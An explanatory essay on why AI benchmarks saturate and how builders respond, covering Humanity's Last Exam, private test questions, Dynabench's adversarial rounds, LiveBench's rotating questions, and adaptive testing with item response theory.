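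A test can be too hard to separate models, as well as too easy. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, a difference of seven or eight questions in 2,500. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has lasted longer than its builders thought it might. They considered it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February 2026. In the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models' scores on the exam spanned more than 11 points. Models have kept improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, but the name suggests a selection from the exam, so that score isn't directly comparable with the 38%.

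Some of the exam's difficulty comes from wrong official answers. Models that answer these questions correctly are marked wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail also collects faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, and the models were marked wrong on all of them. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis in which the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If that is right, the reviewers missed many faulty questions, and the exam will stop distinguishing between good models well before their scores reach 100%.

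### Keeping the questions secret

The main argument for hidden tests is that models can't memorise questions they have never seen. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

Hidden questions can also be used to check scores on public ones, which is why Phan and colleagues kept some of their questions private. Suppose a model scores 50% on 2,500 public questions and 40% on 500 private ones of the same kind. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, and the model has probably been trained on the public questions or tuned to do well on them.

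Models can still learn the skill a test measures when its questions are kept private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise builders not to rely on private questions alone. The advice is sensible, but the finding rests on only four private benchmarks.

The comparison also doesn't measure whether hiding questions makes scores more trustworthy, which is the main reason to hide them. If five models tie at 90% on a private test, the test is saturated, but a buyer has more reason to believe the 90% than if the questions were public.

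Hiding questions keeps outsiders from rechecking the official answers or looking for specific weaknesses. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testers can only test a model that runs solely on its developer's servers by sending the questions there and trusting the developer not to train on them.

### Dynabench and questions written to fool a model

Kiela and colleagues wanted a test that would get harder as models improved. On their platform, Dynabench, people use a web page to write examples that they hope a current model will get wrong. Other people check that the model's answers were wrong. Researchers use the collected examples to test models and to train a stronger one, which becomes the target for the next round.

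In the hate-speech task, trained analysts wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and the target model misclassified 43.9% of them. The researchers retrained the model after each round, and its error rate fell. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

This kind of test is expensive. Each example in Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote in the same way, cost about a dollar to create and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary datasets for the same task. Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra cost could be a bargain if the test lasts longer. But the cost also rises as models improve. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten, and Kiela and colleagues expected the work to increasingly need expert linguists.

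A benchmark designed to be updated in rounds also becomes a fixed test once people stop adding rounds. Adversarial NLI's creators described it as a moving target that would not saturate like a static benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues analysed 60 benchmarks, including the 2020 version of Adversarial NLI but not Dynabench. They still name Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, but without results from it they can't show that it did.

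### What a test made of one model's mistakes measures

Bowman and Dahl object that questions chosen to defeat one model need not represent the task. Suppose model A gets 10% of all questions wrong and model B gets 20% wrong, with mistakes unrelated to A's. A test built entirely from A's mistakes would give A a score of zero and B about 80%, even though B is the worse model overall.

A test built from questions that a target model gets wrong rewards developers for making a model different from the target, even if it is no better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the data the target was trained on. The test also leaves out whatever the target already does well, so it may no longer cover skills that the task needs.

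They would rather improve ordinary tests, for example by having experts fill gaps in the questions that crowdworkers have written. This is also expensive, and they estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars at $15 an hour. They do see a use for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool, so that no single system determines which questions count.

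Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural questions are a risk, but argue that a model's worst performance matters more than its average when people rely on it in critical systems. As safeguards, they suggest that writers could start from real sentences, such as product reviews, and try to fool several models with different designs at once. They also say researchers should test new models on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, as well as on the latest round.

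Adopting that last safeguard means conceding much of the objection, because it leaves fixed tests to measure ordinary performance. Using several target models helps only if future models make similar mistakes, which Kiela and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. Their argument is stronger for safety-critical uses, where finding even a rare serious failure is valuable, than for ranking models in general.

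The same objection applies to two of the harder successors. Kazemi and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench Extra Hard may not compare their two reference models fairly with others. Phan and colleagues say that the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly by design. MMLU-Pro is less exposed to this problem because its filter used small, weak models from several families. It removed questions that most of them answered correctly, so it didn't select for any leading model's mistakes.

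### LiveBench's scheduled replacements

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) bases its questions on recent mathematics competitions, news articles, scientific papers and datasets, so it doesn't need people to write questions that fool a model. One task inserts common misspellings into the summary of a recent paper and asks the model to correct them without changing anything else. Every question has a definite right answer, so a program can mark the responses.

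White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would change in about six months. They keep the newest questions secret for a month. To limit costs, they generated many questions automatically and tested at most 50 models on about 200 new questions a month.

The early updates were slower than planned. A version of the paper with results from late November 2024, five months after the launch, describes only two updates, which added 90 questions and replaced 132, out of a total of 1,000. White and colleagues report that the order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions. But those versions shared roughly nine tenths of their questions, so the order had little room to change.

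LiveBench was still in use almost two years after its launch. *Position*, a May 2026 paper about claims of record results, collected scores for 58 models from recent updates to the LiveBench leaderboard. By then the test had grown from six categories to seven.

Regularly replacing questions did not stop the best models' scores from converging. OpenAI's o1-preview led with 64.7% in late 2024, about six points ahead of the next model. By the time of Akhtar and colleagues' study, the top five models were almost tied at about 79%. White and colleagues had aimed for top models to score between 30% and 70%, so the new questions had not become hard enough. Replacing questions does make a tie easier to interpret, because memorised answers are less likely to have caused it.

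### New questions and old scores

Replacing a test's questions means new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless some models are tested on both versions or some questions carry over. LiveBench runs the models on its leaderboard on each month's new questions, but it keeps only the best or most popular models, so eventually none of the earlier ones remain. Developers also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can test them again.

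A builder can instead link versions by keeping some questions from one to the next, but those questions are the most likely to have leaked. Suppose a new model's true accuracy is 70% on both old and new questions, and it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the old ones. It will score 76% on the old questions and 70% on the new. Anyone using the old questions to compare versions would wrongly conclude that the new ones are six points harder, and would adjust every score on the new version upwards. Keeping the shared questions secret would prevent this error, which is a better reason to hide them than the hope that a secret test will resist saturation.

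Kiela and colleagues are less worried about losing the ability to compare scores across tests. They point out that machine translation researchers already accept that scores on a 2016 test set aren't comparable with scores on the 2014 one. This doesn't matter for ranking this year's systems, but measuring progress over several years requires a link between the tests, such as the common scale that Epoch AI built.

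### Choosing questions to suit the model

Adaptive testing gets more information out of the questions a benchmark already has. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), using item response theory. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Before the test, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, $a_j$, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.
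2. The language model answers a question, and a program updates its estimate of the model's ability, $\theta$.
3. The program picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, and repeats the process.

The information in question $j$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big)$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly. For a given discrimination, the information is greatest when that chance is 50%. The product $P(1-P)$ is then 0.25, compared with about 0.02 when the chance is 98%. One well-matched question therefore reveals as much as about 13 questions that the model almost always gets right.

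The formula should also keep many faulty questions out of the test. If the official answer is wrong, better models are no more likely than weaker ones to match it, so the question's discrimination is low. Because the formula squares the discrimination, the program will rarely choose that question.

Fluid Benchmarking did better on validity, variance and saturation than every alternative Hofmann and colleagues tried. They measured validity by rank distance, which is lower when a test ranks models closer to their expected order. Its rank distance was 10.1 in the first published comparison and 8.3 in the last. The variance of a model's score from one step to the next ranged from 10.7 down to 4.9. Choosing questions at random while keeping the same statistical model made the rankings less accurate, though the difference shrank as the number of questions grew. Fluid Benchmarking also did better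 than plain accuracy measured on the full benchmark.

Adaptive testing can postpone saturation, but it can only choose from existing questions, which may all be too easy for the best models. Suppose every question has a discrimination of 1, and the hardest has a difficulty three units below the best model's ability. The model will get that question right about 95% of the time, and its answer will provide less than a fifth as much information about its ability as its answer to a question whose difficulty matched that ability.

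Adaptive testing also makes it harder to see where a model fails. Two models may answer largely different questions, so a reader can't directly compare their accuracy on a given type of question. A benchmark builder who wants to report specific weaknesses has to give every model some of the same questions, including many that are too easy or too hard to make the overall score more precise.
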